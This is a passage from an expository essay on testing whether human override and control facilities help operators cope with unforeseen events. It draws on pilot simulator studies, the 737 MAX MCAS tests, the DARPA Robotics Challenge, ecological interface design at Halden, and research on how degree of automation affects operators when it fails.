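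Bloomfield and Rushby designed much of Assurance 2.0 to address this problem. Whoever writes the argument must search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one, much as engineers log hazards. A separate team can also write a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false. This team has the easier job, because one strong defeater is enough. For the delivery robot, it might look for a single street where the connection drops long enough for the robot to reach the road.

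This helps only if people search seriously for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search can suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. An author can answer ten easy objections and end up more confident than before. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias among the possible defeaters, but a biased author is poorly placed to judge whether that defeater applies.

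Leveson would prefer not to base certification on an argument for safety. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody selects what to show the regulator. Her method of hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to the ways it could happen. According to her slides, it revealed so many ways a US missile defence system could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended.

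This impressive result favours looking for danger over looking for reassurance, but it may not count against Assurance 2.0, since a countercase team could use the same method. A fixed process keeps a company from hiding bad results, but the analysts who follow it still have to think of the scenarios, and they can stop too early as well.

Two teams that search separately can roughly estimate how many defeaters they have missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 defeaters in the delivery robot's argument and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it has probably found about 60 percent of all the defeaters, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. The estimate assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams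 tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher, and for unlisted events it could be much higher.

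## Can an experiment stage a situation nobody expected?

The argument for the delivery robot's override relied partly on an experiment that hid faults from the operator. Experimenters like such tests because the operator is in much the same position as someone facing a real surprise. Critics object that the evaluator knew about the fault all along, which is the argument from the written scenario.

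Both are right, but one is about operators and the other is about designers. An evaluator only has to hide the event from the operators to test whether they can cope without preparation. Testing whether the designers left a gap in the control facility also requires hiding the event from them, at least until they have finished their work. The best-known experiments, which come from aviation, hid events only from the pilots.

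### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented the way pilots practise them in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

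The three emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018) adds that the pilots' responses varied more in the unfamiliar versions and that some pilots could not tell what was wrong. These pilots evidently knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out, but they could not recognise when a procedure applied. An evaluator who had tested only the practised versions would have rated all 18 pilots as fully prepared.

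Kinney also criticises the design because the other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and acted only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. A first officer might find it especially odd for a captain never to take the initiative. Having a passive colleague could have exaggerated the pilots' difficulties, since that passivity matters most when a pilot is confused.

In another experiment that Kinney describes, Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect. They taught pilots to recover from stalls at high and low altitude. At the first attempt, 73 percent applied the correct procedure to both, and training continued until everyone was proficient. The instructors then set up an approach and told the pilots that they would fly by hand after reaching a point at 480 feet, where the weather might be a factor. At 2,100 feet, a strong tailwind caused a stall, and only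 22 percent of the pilots applied the correct procedure.

The instructors' story probably made the stall more surprising than secrecy alone would have. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the instructors gave them something to expect at the wrong moment. But surprise may not explain the entire fall from 73 to 22 percent, because a stall caused by a tailwind during an approach could also be harder to recognise than a stall in a lesson.

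### Practice for a combination that is new

Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether unpredictable training would help pilots handle an event they had never practised. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot made 14 practice runs with either a failed engine or a faulty rudder.

One group of pilots had predictable practice. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, then repeated much the same run several times. For the other group, the researchers alternated the kinds of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots learned only that something would go wrong.

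In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost 80 percent of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately but never both together, and nobody had shown them how to land in that condition. At low speed, the uneven thrust overpowers the controls, so a pilot who slows down and then adds power can lose control of the aircraft. Three pilots in the predictable group added power after the controls stopped responding, which made things worse.

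Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control completely. This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, and the researchers found no difference in basic flying skill that could explain it. However, they tested the pilots the same day they practiced, so the benefit may fade.

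Varied practice did not seem to help with surprises in general. The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, unrelated to what they had practised, and the groups handled it about equally well. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that varied practice taught the pilots how uneven thrust behaves rather than how to stay calm when something odd happens.

The pilots also rated how much the double failure had surprised them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 after predictable practice and 2.5 after varied practice, and nobody gave it a 5. The event was hidden and its combination of faults was new, but it surprised the pilots only moderately. This partly supports the critics, because someone who has just practised 14 malfunctions has good reason to expect another.

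### A surprise works once

Surprise is different from startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes startle as a fast bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud noise. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, so it can build slowly, and even the absence of an event can cause it. People flinch at a loud bang even after a warning, so an evaluator can startle the same person repeatedly. She cannot repeat a surprise, however, because the first occurrence changes what that person expects.

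Experimenters sometimes produce a different reaction from the one they want. Kinney describes a study by Martin and colleagues, who sounded a cargo fire bell and then a loud bang just before pilots had to decide whether to land. About a third of the pilots performed worse. The researchers attributed this to startle, which they did not measure. There was no fire for the pilots to deal with, so the bell may have confused or distracted them rather than startled them.

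Physical measurements can help here. Kinney found that pilots' hearts beat faster and their pupils widened more during an unexpected engine failure, but the pilots with the strongest reactions did not perform worse. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that more severe startle was associated with slower responses to a secondary sound-based task. An evaluator should therefore measure people's reactions and performance separately, because a racing heart does not show that somebody failed to use the override.

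In experiments on automated cars, drivers took over faster when they had already met another take-over scenario in the same experiment. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) found this by analysing 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from a request or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The result held in comparisons of conditions within each study, in correlations across studies, and in a statistical model that combined both.

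An experiment that averages several take-overs per person can underestimate how long a driver takes when a take-over is unexpected. For example, if a driver takes 4 seconds the first time and 2.5 seconds on each of the next four, the average is 2.8 seconds. A driver whose car has needed no help for eight months would probably take closer to 4. These figures are invented, but the bias is in the direction that Zhang and colleagues found.

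One event can also put people on guard for a different one. *When Context Dominates* (2026) studied drivers' take-overs under several hazards without fully randomising their order. It acknowledges that an early, more uncertain hazard may have made the drivers more vigilant, which could explain why they responded faster and more steadily to later crashes. The Dutch researchers dealt with this problem by accepting some loss of surprise. They put the false airspeed reading before the main test so that both groups would have had one recent surprise.

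Take-over times are also hard to compare between experiments. Zhang and colleagues mention averages of 0.87 seconds when drivers had to brake for a red stop sign and 19.8 seconds when a request began a 60-second countdown. Liang (2025) notes that drivers with more time tend to take longer and to take over better. The shorter average therefore doesn't show that the first car had the better control facility, since its drivers may just have had to hurry.

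Expectation affects whether people notice an event. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) pooled 35 studies that used realistic flight simulations of rare events, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. How often pilots missed the event depended heavily on whether they had reason to expect it, where it occurred, and whether they were using a display that draws the planned route as a path through the sky.

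Besides pooling data, researchers can get around the shortage of first encounters by calculating what people will miss. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, checked a computer model of visual attention against pooled data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events. A designer could use such a model to compare displays without exposing pilots to an event that can surprise each of them only once. But the model predicts only whether people will notice an event, and somebody still has to specify the event.

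### How many people one comparison takes

If each person provides only one usable trial, an evaluator needs a lot of people. Suppose 60 percent of operators rescue a robot with the old override and 80 percent with a new one. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

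Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, 0.7. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The two terms in the numerator, 1.27 and 0.53, add up to 1.80. Squaring this gives about 3.25, and dividing by 0.04 gives just over 81, so she needs 82 people per group, or 164 altogether.

| Success with the old override | Success with the new override | People needed per group |
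|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 32 |
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |

With 20 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 80 percent is only about 28 percent. Ten per group was enough for the Dutch researchers because the difference they found was 70 percentage points. Useful improvements to an override will often be much smaller, but few laboratories can recruit the hundreds of pilots needed to detect them.

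An evaluator can compare two overrides with fewer operators by giving each operator two different surprises, one with each override. Half the operators might face a blocked camera with the old override and then a stuck wheel with the new one, while the other half face the same faults in the same order but use the new override first. The second surprise will be weaker because the operators are now on guard, so the evaluator should also report the results for the first surprise alone.

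Long quiet periods before the event would make it more surprising but take a lot of time. If each of the 164 people first works for three uneventful hours, the experiment needs 492 hours of quiet work to get 164 answers. Participants may also tell colleagues who have not yet taken part about the event. With several versions of the event, a leak would spoil only some of the trials.

### The alarms missing from Boeing's tests

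The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a test includes the right malfunction without everything that comes with it. Boeing gave this aircraft a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant force on the control column is called trimming. The original version worked as follows:

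1. The pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.
2. A sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of the two sensors was enough.
3. MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they had done so, MCAS lowered the nose again.

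The pilots also had two cutout switches, which disconnected all electric trim, automatic or not, from the motor that moved the stabiliser, leaving the crew to trim by hand. The crew thus had two control facilities, the trim switches for correcting a single action and the cutout switches for stopping the automation altogether.

In its safety assessment, Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company expected pilots to readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the force on the control column, and to immediately trim the aircraft to relieve that force. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes setting the cutout switches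 and trimming by hand. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would respond in time.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have, so the trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose went down. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty sensor or the other warnings a faulty sensor sets off.

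On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. In both cases, one sensor gave far too high a reading. This activated MCAS and also triggered the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to recognise a runaway stabiliser while dealing with these other warnings.

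MCAS lowered the nose of the Lion Air plane more than 20 times in six minutes, and each time the crew countered it with one of their control facilities, the electric trim switches, though not fully at the end. A log of overrides would have recorded a long series of apparently successful interventions on a flight that was about to crash. Evaluators should count an intervention as successful only if it solves the problem for long enough to matter.

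A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain set the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return and set them to cutout again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed. The switches clearly could work, but the NTSB points out that even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Before the second crash, the US aviation regulator had described the signs of the fault and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there, so the event was no longer unforeseen. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column, and shortly before the crash the flight data were consistent with the switches being back on. A control can be inadequate even for people who know about the event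 if it leaves them with a second problem.

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the regulator included having manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault and developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports and stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

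These tests weaken the earlier argument for experiments, that an evaluator need not foresee an event if she can reproduce its effects. Boeing carefully reproduced one effect of the faulty sensor but left out others that competed for the pilots' attention. An evaluator has to know all the effects that matter in order to simulate them, which can be as hard as foreseeing the event.

A better method is to introduce the fault at its source. If an evaluator feeds a false sensor reading into a simulator that reproduces how the aircraft's systems are connected, the simulator will compute the consequences. The column will shake and the alerts will appear even if she foresaw only the fault and not the situation it creates. The test will still leave out any connection that the simulator's builders overlooked.

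She would also need enough crews. If one crew in ten would fail to respond in time, a test of ten crews would still show no failures 35 percent of the time. She would need 29 crews for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A few successful simulator sessions are therefore weak evidence for an assumption on which hundreds of lives depend.

### A surprise chosen by the organisers

The pilots in Casner's experiment knew the emergencies but not the form they would take, whereas the teams at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, knew nothing about the surprise except that there would be one. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) describes how nearly two dozen robots worked through simulated disaster zones after a year and a half of intensive preparation. DARPA chose the tasks, so the teams did not write the test they prepared their robots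 for.

The teams knew a good deal beforehand. *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course* (Crowe, 2015) reports that they could walk through the course a few days before the competition. They knew they would have an hour for eight tasks, though not what one of those tasks would be. They also knew communication would be poor. Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* explains that the organisers planned to disrupt the link between operators and robots for up to a minute at a time, because lost communication had been a serious problem for robots at Fukushima.

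Of the 23 teams that competed, 19 scored points and 10 won more than half of the points available, according to Robohub. The three best teams completed all eight tasks, including the surprise task. It is much harder to judge from the overall scores how the other teams handled surprise, because a team could do well without completing that task. If a robot fell over or ran out of time before reaching it, the run did not test whether its operators could improvise.

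Two of the top three teams used adjustable autonomy. IHMC, which came second, had a sliding scale that let an operator take control when the robot seemed stuck or predicted problems. The Robot Report says Carnegie Mellon's team, which came third, worked in a similar way, while fourth-placed NimbRo controlled its robot more directly and used nine people for different tasks. This suggests that sharing control is a practical way to handle an unknown task, but it doesn't show that sharing control is better, because the teams also differed in their robots and amount of practice.

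Outside organisers can also make a test easier. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) criticises the finals as full of compromises and says that only one of the eight tasks first proposed was kept unchanged. For instance, the robots no longer had to climb into a vehicle, because the teams could place them inside before the clock started. An agency that has paid for a competition may not want every robot to fail. The teams could also guess that the surprise would be something a robot could do on that course within a few minutes, which excludes most of what goes wrong in a real disaster.

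### What staging achieves for each grade

Experiments work best when only the timing of the event is unknown. The evaluator can hide the event among ordinary work, mislead participants about when to expect it, and ask them afterwards how surprised they were. If most say they expected it, the test was closer to a drill. She should report results separately for those who were surprised, but be careful about comparing them with the rest, who may also be better operators.

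A surprise works only once per person, but this matters less when the surprise is a new combination of familiar faults, because the evaluator can give different people different combinations. Twenty known faults make 190 pairs. She could draw 82 of these at random and give each pair to two people, one with the old override and one with the new. The comparison would then apply to pairs of known faults in general instead of one carefully chosen emergency. She would not learn which pairs are the most dangerous, since only two people would meet each one.

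Events of an unlisted kind are harder to stage, but an evaluator can at least check whether the designers had considered them. Before outsiders start to invent events, the designers could finish the system, write down every kind of event they considered and seal the list. If the outsiders then stage 20 events and 14 are of kinds on the list, only the other six test whether the facility helps with something its designers did not foresee. The operators should not write such a list just before the test, because thinking about possible events would prepare them.

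Six events is a small sample, and it will reflect what one group of outsiders found easy to imagine and safe to build. An event that neither the designers nor the outsiders thought of can enter the experiment only by accident, as the shiny surfaces did in Birmingham, and nobody can count on enough such accidents to measure a success rate.

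## Do results on staged surprises carry over to other surprises?

Suppose a new override helps operators in five staged surprises. It will help with a sixth only if the sixth has something relevant in common with those five. If all five spoiled the robot's camera picture, for example, the results are a poor guide to whether the override will help when a wheel comes loose.

If an evaluator could draw events at random from a complete list, she would not need to know what they had in common. Five successes in five draws would give her 95 percent confidence that the override helps with at least 55 percent of the events on the list, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Fourteen successes in fourteen draws would raise the 55 percent to about 80 percent.

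No such list exists, and staging more events does not make up for the lack if they all leave out whatever is hard to imagine or build. So she needs a reason to think that what helped in the tests will also help elsewhere. The most developed attempt to give one comes from nuclear control rooms.

### Displays that show what ought to be true

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by how new they are to operators and designers. Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skills to handle them. Other events are unfamiliar to operators, but designers anticipated them and provided a procedure or an automatic response. When an event is one that neither group expected, operators have to improvise. Rasmussen's laboratory had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and traced the errors behind them to unfamiliar situations that designers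 had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

Designers usually decide what a control room should display by choosing a set of events and working out what operators would need to know to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method cannot, by definition, cover unanticipated events. A nuclear plant's *design basis*, the set of events it is built to withstand, consists of representative scenarios that engineers judged likely and severe enough to consider, and nobody regards it as a full list.

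Ecological interface design starts from how the plant works. In a healthy plant, many relationships between measurements hold because of physics or because of how engineers built the plant. These relationships are called constraints. A fault breaks at least one of them, so an operator who can see the constraints can tell that something is wrong without recognising the event.

A water tank is a simple case. Whatever flows in must either flow out or stay in the tank, so this difference should be zero:

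*r* = *F*_in − *F*_out − d*M*/d*t*

Here *F*_in and *F*_out are the flows in and out, and d*M*/d*t* is the rate at which the mass of water in the tank grows. Suppose 10 kilograms flow in every second, 8 flow out, and the tank gains only 0.5. Each reading may be within its normal range, so no alarm sounds, but *r* is 1.5, which means 1.5 kilograms of water a second are unaccounted for. The operator knows where to look, though she doesn't know the cause, which could be a crack, an open valve or a faulty meter.

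She could not have calculated *r* with one of the three measurements missing. Since nobody can know which constraint an unlisted fault will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that designers must display all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals. To find them, designers describe the plant at several levels. For process plants there are usually five:

1. The purposes of the plant, such as producing power safely.
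2. The flows of mass and energy that serve those purposes.
3. General functions, such as cooling.
4. The equipment that performs each function.
5. What the equipment looks like and where it is.

An operator can start near the top, find an energy balance that is off, and then look only at the equipment connected to it.

The same idea would work for a delivery robot. A display could compare how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved, as measured by satellite positioning. If the wheels have turned ten metres and the robot has moved two, it may be on ice, caught on a kerb, or in some situation nobody has thought of. Whatever the cause, the remote operator has a reason to look closer and perhaps take over.

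The method can miss problems. If each of the three tank measurements has a random error of 0.3 kilograms a second, *r* has an error of about 0.5, so a leak of 1.5 stands out but a leak of 0.5 does not. Designers can also overlook a constraint, and some dangerous events break none of the displayed ones. When a robot rolls into the path of a cyclist, for example, its motion may match its wheel rotation exactly. Vicente and Rasmussen also acknowledge that operators may not notice or correctly interpret what a display shows.

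### The test at Halden

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested such displays in a full nuclear simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The six licensed crews came from a plant identical to the one simulated, and each had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

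The researchers compared a traditional display, an advanced display and an ecological display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams of pipes and pumps but added some graphics and small trend charts. The crews trained for seven hours and then worked through six scenarios. They could resolve three of these with plant procedures. The other three involved failures that the plant's owners had not anticipated and that no procedure could resolve.

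In every scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, during which an attentive operator might notice a problem. The crew then usually had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with it. Experts had worked out the best responses in advance, and an observer awarded points for carrying them out.

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure resolves the event | Little difference between displays | Little difference |
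| No procedure resolves it | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

This pattern was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) after the researchers adjusted the scores for workload, and it accounted for 12 percent of the variation. Averaged over all conditions, the displays did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.41).

The team also analysed situation awareness, which is how well operators understand what the plant is doing. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in events beyond the design basis but not in events within it. This fits the main result but does not independently confirm it, because both findings come from the same crews and scenarios.

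The ecological displays helped when operators had to notice a problem that nobody had prepared them for, as the theory predicts, but not in the procedural scenarios. If the displays had merely been easier to read, they should have helped in both cases. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore find this pattern more useful than an improvement in every scenario.

But the theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, and there wasn't one. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators spent more of this period carrying out actions they had already decided on, which takes less problem-solving. They also note that the ecological displays came with no new controls, so operators acted on the plant in the same way in all three conditions. This matters for the design of control facilities because a display can help people notice that a machine is going wrong without making it easier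 for them to take over.

The result is much less certain to hold for other unanticipated events than the *p*-value suggests. The analysis treated the six crews, but not the three events, as a sample from a larger population, so the *p*-value bears only on whether other crews would show the same pattern. If the researchers rotated the displays evenly, only two crews met each event with the ecological displays, and a single event that happened to suit those displays could have produced much of the difference.

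The scoring raises another doubt, because experts had to decide in advance how crews should respond to events meant to require improvisation. A crew that found a good solution the experts had missed could have scored badly.

### From a sample of scenarios to a whole control room

Regulators have to generalise from staged surprises to others whenever a company proposes a new control room. They cannot cause accidents in a working plant to see whether its operators cope. *A Quasi-Experimental Model of Complex Human–Machine System Validation* (O'Hara, 1999) describes the alternative of testing the whole system in advance and inferring from the tests how it will perform in operation.

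The detailed method comes from *Integrated System Validation*, review criteria that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues wrote for US nuclear regulators in 1997. Crews use the complete control room, with its procedures and alarms, on a simulator that behaves like the plant. O'Hara and colleagues concede that no amount of testing can prove a design will always perform acceptably. Testing can only show that the design has withstood challenges, so testers have to make a serious attempt to make it fail.

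The inference from the tests to the real plant depends on four kinds of validity:

- *System representation.* The simulator, displays, crews and events are sufficiently like the real ones.
- *Performance representation.* The measures capture what matters for safety.
- *Test design.* The way the evaluators run the tests does not distort the results. If they always gave the hard scenarios to inexperienced crews, for example, nobody could tell whether a failure was due to the scenario or the crew.
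- *Statistical conclusion.* The data support the verdict that the evaluators draw from them.

To make a test represent the real system, O'Hara and colleagues separate what stays the same in a plant from what varies. The displays stay the same, so the simulator should copy them closely. Crews and events vary too much to include them all, so evaluators should identify the characteristics likely to affect performance and sample across each one. The events should include failed instruments, failed displays and accidents beyond the design basis. Some events should have a procedure and others should not. Crews should also face fatigue, poor lighting and sudden jumps in workload.

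O'Hara and colleagues warn against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or bound to end well. They also exclude as participants members of the organisation that designed the control room, and crews picked because they are known to be good.

This approach replaces the missing list of events with a much shorter list of characteristics. An event nobody has imagined may still place familiar demands on a crew, such as a high workload, a misleading instrument and no procedure. If crews cope across the full range of these demands, there is some reason to expect them to cope with the new event. Five characteristics with three levels each give 243 combinations, but as few as 11 scenarios can cover every pair of levels from any two characteristics. An evaluator who uses only those 11 has to assume that problems rarely depend on a combination of three or more characteristics.

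The approach is weakest when the difficulty comes from a characteristic that nobody put on the list. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost water. Operators judged the amount of water by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into that tank, and an operator took the high level to mean that there was too much water. He later testified that for events outside the designers' expectations, "the indications are insufficient". Scenarios that varied workload, lighting and fatigue would not have revealed that the level could be high while the reactor was losing water.

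O'Hara and colleagues also want evaluators to measure workload and situation awareness as well as plant safety. Skilled operators can often compensate for a poor design, so the plant may stay safe during a test even though its crew had no attention to spare. A slightly harder event could then be too much for them. Evaluators of an override have the same reason to record how narrowly operators succeeded. Operators who stopped the robot with half a second left, rather than ten seconds, have almost no margin for an unfamiliar event.

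### Does more automation make failures worse?

The *lumberjack effect*, a well-known finding about automation, may not carry over from the laboratory to the control room. The effect is that a higher *degree of automation* improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more of a task, or moves from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. People often use a control facility to take over from failing automation, so the effect bears on when they will need one and how well they will use it.

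Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the main support for the lumberjack effect is their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
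|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, but only two of the six measured that performance, and the same three researchers ran both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

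Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had both worked on the Halden display test, doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to complex work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their test with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which contradicts the lumberjack effect. The expected effects on workload and performance during a failure did not appear.

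Replying to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. They say a complex system's behaviour emerges from many interactions and is essentially unpredictable, so they would rather build general rules from realistic studies than predict what will happen in a control room from simpler experiments.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that a relief valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step. A crew with more help from working software might well find a stuck valve more easily.

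They have four other objections:

- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real effect on performance.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they were "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.

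The small number of crews is a reasonable explanation for why the study did not find the expected harm, because a comparison of two conditions with eight crews will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. It is a poor explanation for why situation awareness rose when it was predicted to fall. To dismiss that result, Wickens and colleagues need their objection to the measure. That objection has some merit, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

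If they are right about the valve, the two sets of results may not conflict. More automation could help both students and professionals deal with faults in the plant but hurt them when the automation itself breaks down. Jamieson and Skraaning would then have found a different result because they staged a different kind of surprise, and the realism of the setting might have mattered little.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The same crews would work with a little automation and with a lot. At each level, a valve would stick in some runs and the procedure system would give a wrong step in others. Wickens and colleagues should expect more automation to do harm only when the procedure system is wrong. If a large enough experiment found no harm in either case, there would be much more reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over.

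Other work in realistic settings covers only parts of the trade-off. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, reports that people doing a complex control task felt less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performed most consistently at the highest level. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied how the level of automation in computerised procedures affected workload and trust. Workload and trust matter, but an operator can trust a procedure system, find it easy to work with and still miss its mistakes.

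The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for a more direct way to learn whether results depend on who takes part. After its first three simulator experiments, the plan set at a March 2018 workshop was to use formerly licensed operators to validate the method and generalise the findings. Repeating an experiment with different people is a good way to test one assumption at a time, if the events stay the same.

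Slides on NASA's training site present the lumberjack effect as a general principle and add that transparency can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness. If so, something like an ecological display of the automation might help people take over from it. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed a difference.

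### When a shared mechanism is enough

How similar two surprises look is a poor guide to whether a result will carry over from one to the other. A stuck valve and a wrong instruction can happen to the same crew in the same control room, yet one can make more automation a good idea and the other a bad one. Ice and a raised kerb have little in common, but both can make a robot's wheels turn without moving it. A better guide is whether the new surprise leaves intact whatever made adjustable autonomy helpful in the tests.

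An evaluator can only ask whether results carry over to other surprises if she knows how the facility helped. She can't learn this from a higher recovery rate alone, so she should also record when operators noticed the problem and what they thought was wrong. Removing the facility in an ablation should also remove the benefit. She should then predict which events the facility will help with and which it won't, and test it on both.

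Outsiders might devise 20 events to test the display that compares the delivery robot's wheels with its position. Before anyone runs them, she finds that 12 of them, such as ice or a rope around an axle, should disturb the comparison, and that 8, such as a gate closing ahead, should not. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Recoveries (invented) | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
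| 12 events that disturb the comparison | 5 | 10 |
| 8 events that do not | 4 | 4 |

If each figure came from enough operators, this would be good evidence that the display works by revealing when the wheels and the position disagree. She could reasonably expect it to help with other events that cause such a disagreement, including ones nobody has listed. If the display had helped just as much with the gate, the overall result would look better, but she would not know why it worked, so she would have less idea when it would fail.

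The expectation still holds only if both measurements keep working during the event. The comparison fails if a tunnel blocks the satellite signal, for example. The operator also needs time to respond and a control that solves the problem, and nothing else about the event must overwhelm her, as the extra alarms may have overwhelmed the 737 MAX crews. For an unlisted event, all these conditions are assumptions, as in the assurance argument for the robot's override.

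Even when the mechanism is well understood, we can't tell from it alone how much the display will help overall. In the invented results, the display raises the recovery rate from 42 to 83 percent in events that disturb the comparison and leaves it at 50 percent in the rest. If a fraction *q* of future surprises disturb the comparison, the overall gain is about 42*q* percentage points. That is 33 points if *q* is 0.8, but only 8 if *q* is 0.2.

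The evaluator cannot estimate *q* from the outsiders' events, because the figure of 12 out of 20 reflects what the outsiders chose to invent. She could base an estimate on real surprises by sorting past incidents with similar robots by whether the wheels and the position disagreed. That estimate would be reliable only if people recorded the incidents fairly completely and future surprises arise in much the same way as past ones.

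## How much can a record of real use prove?

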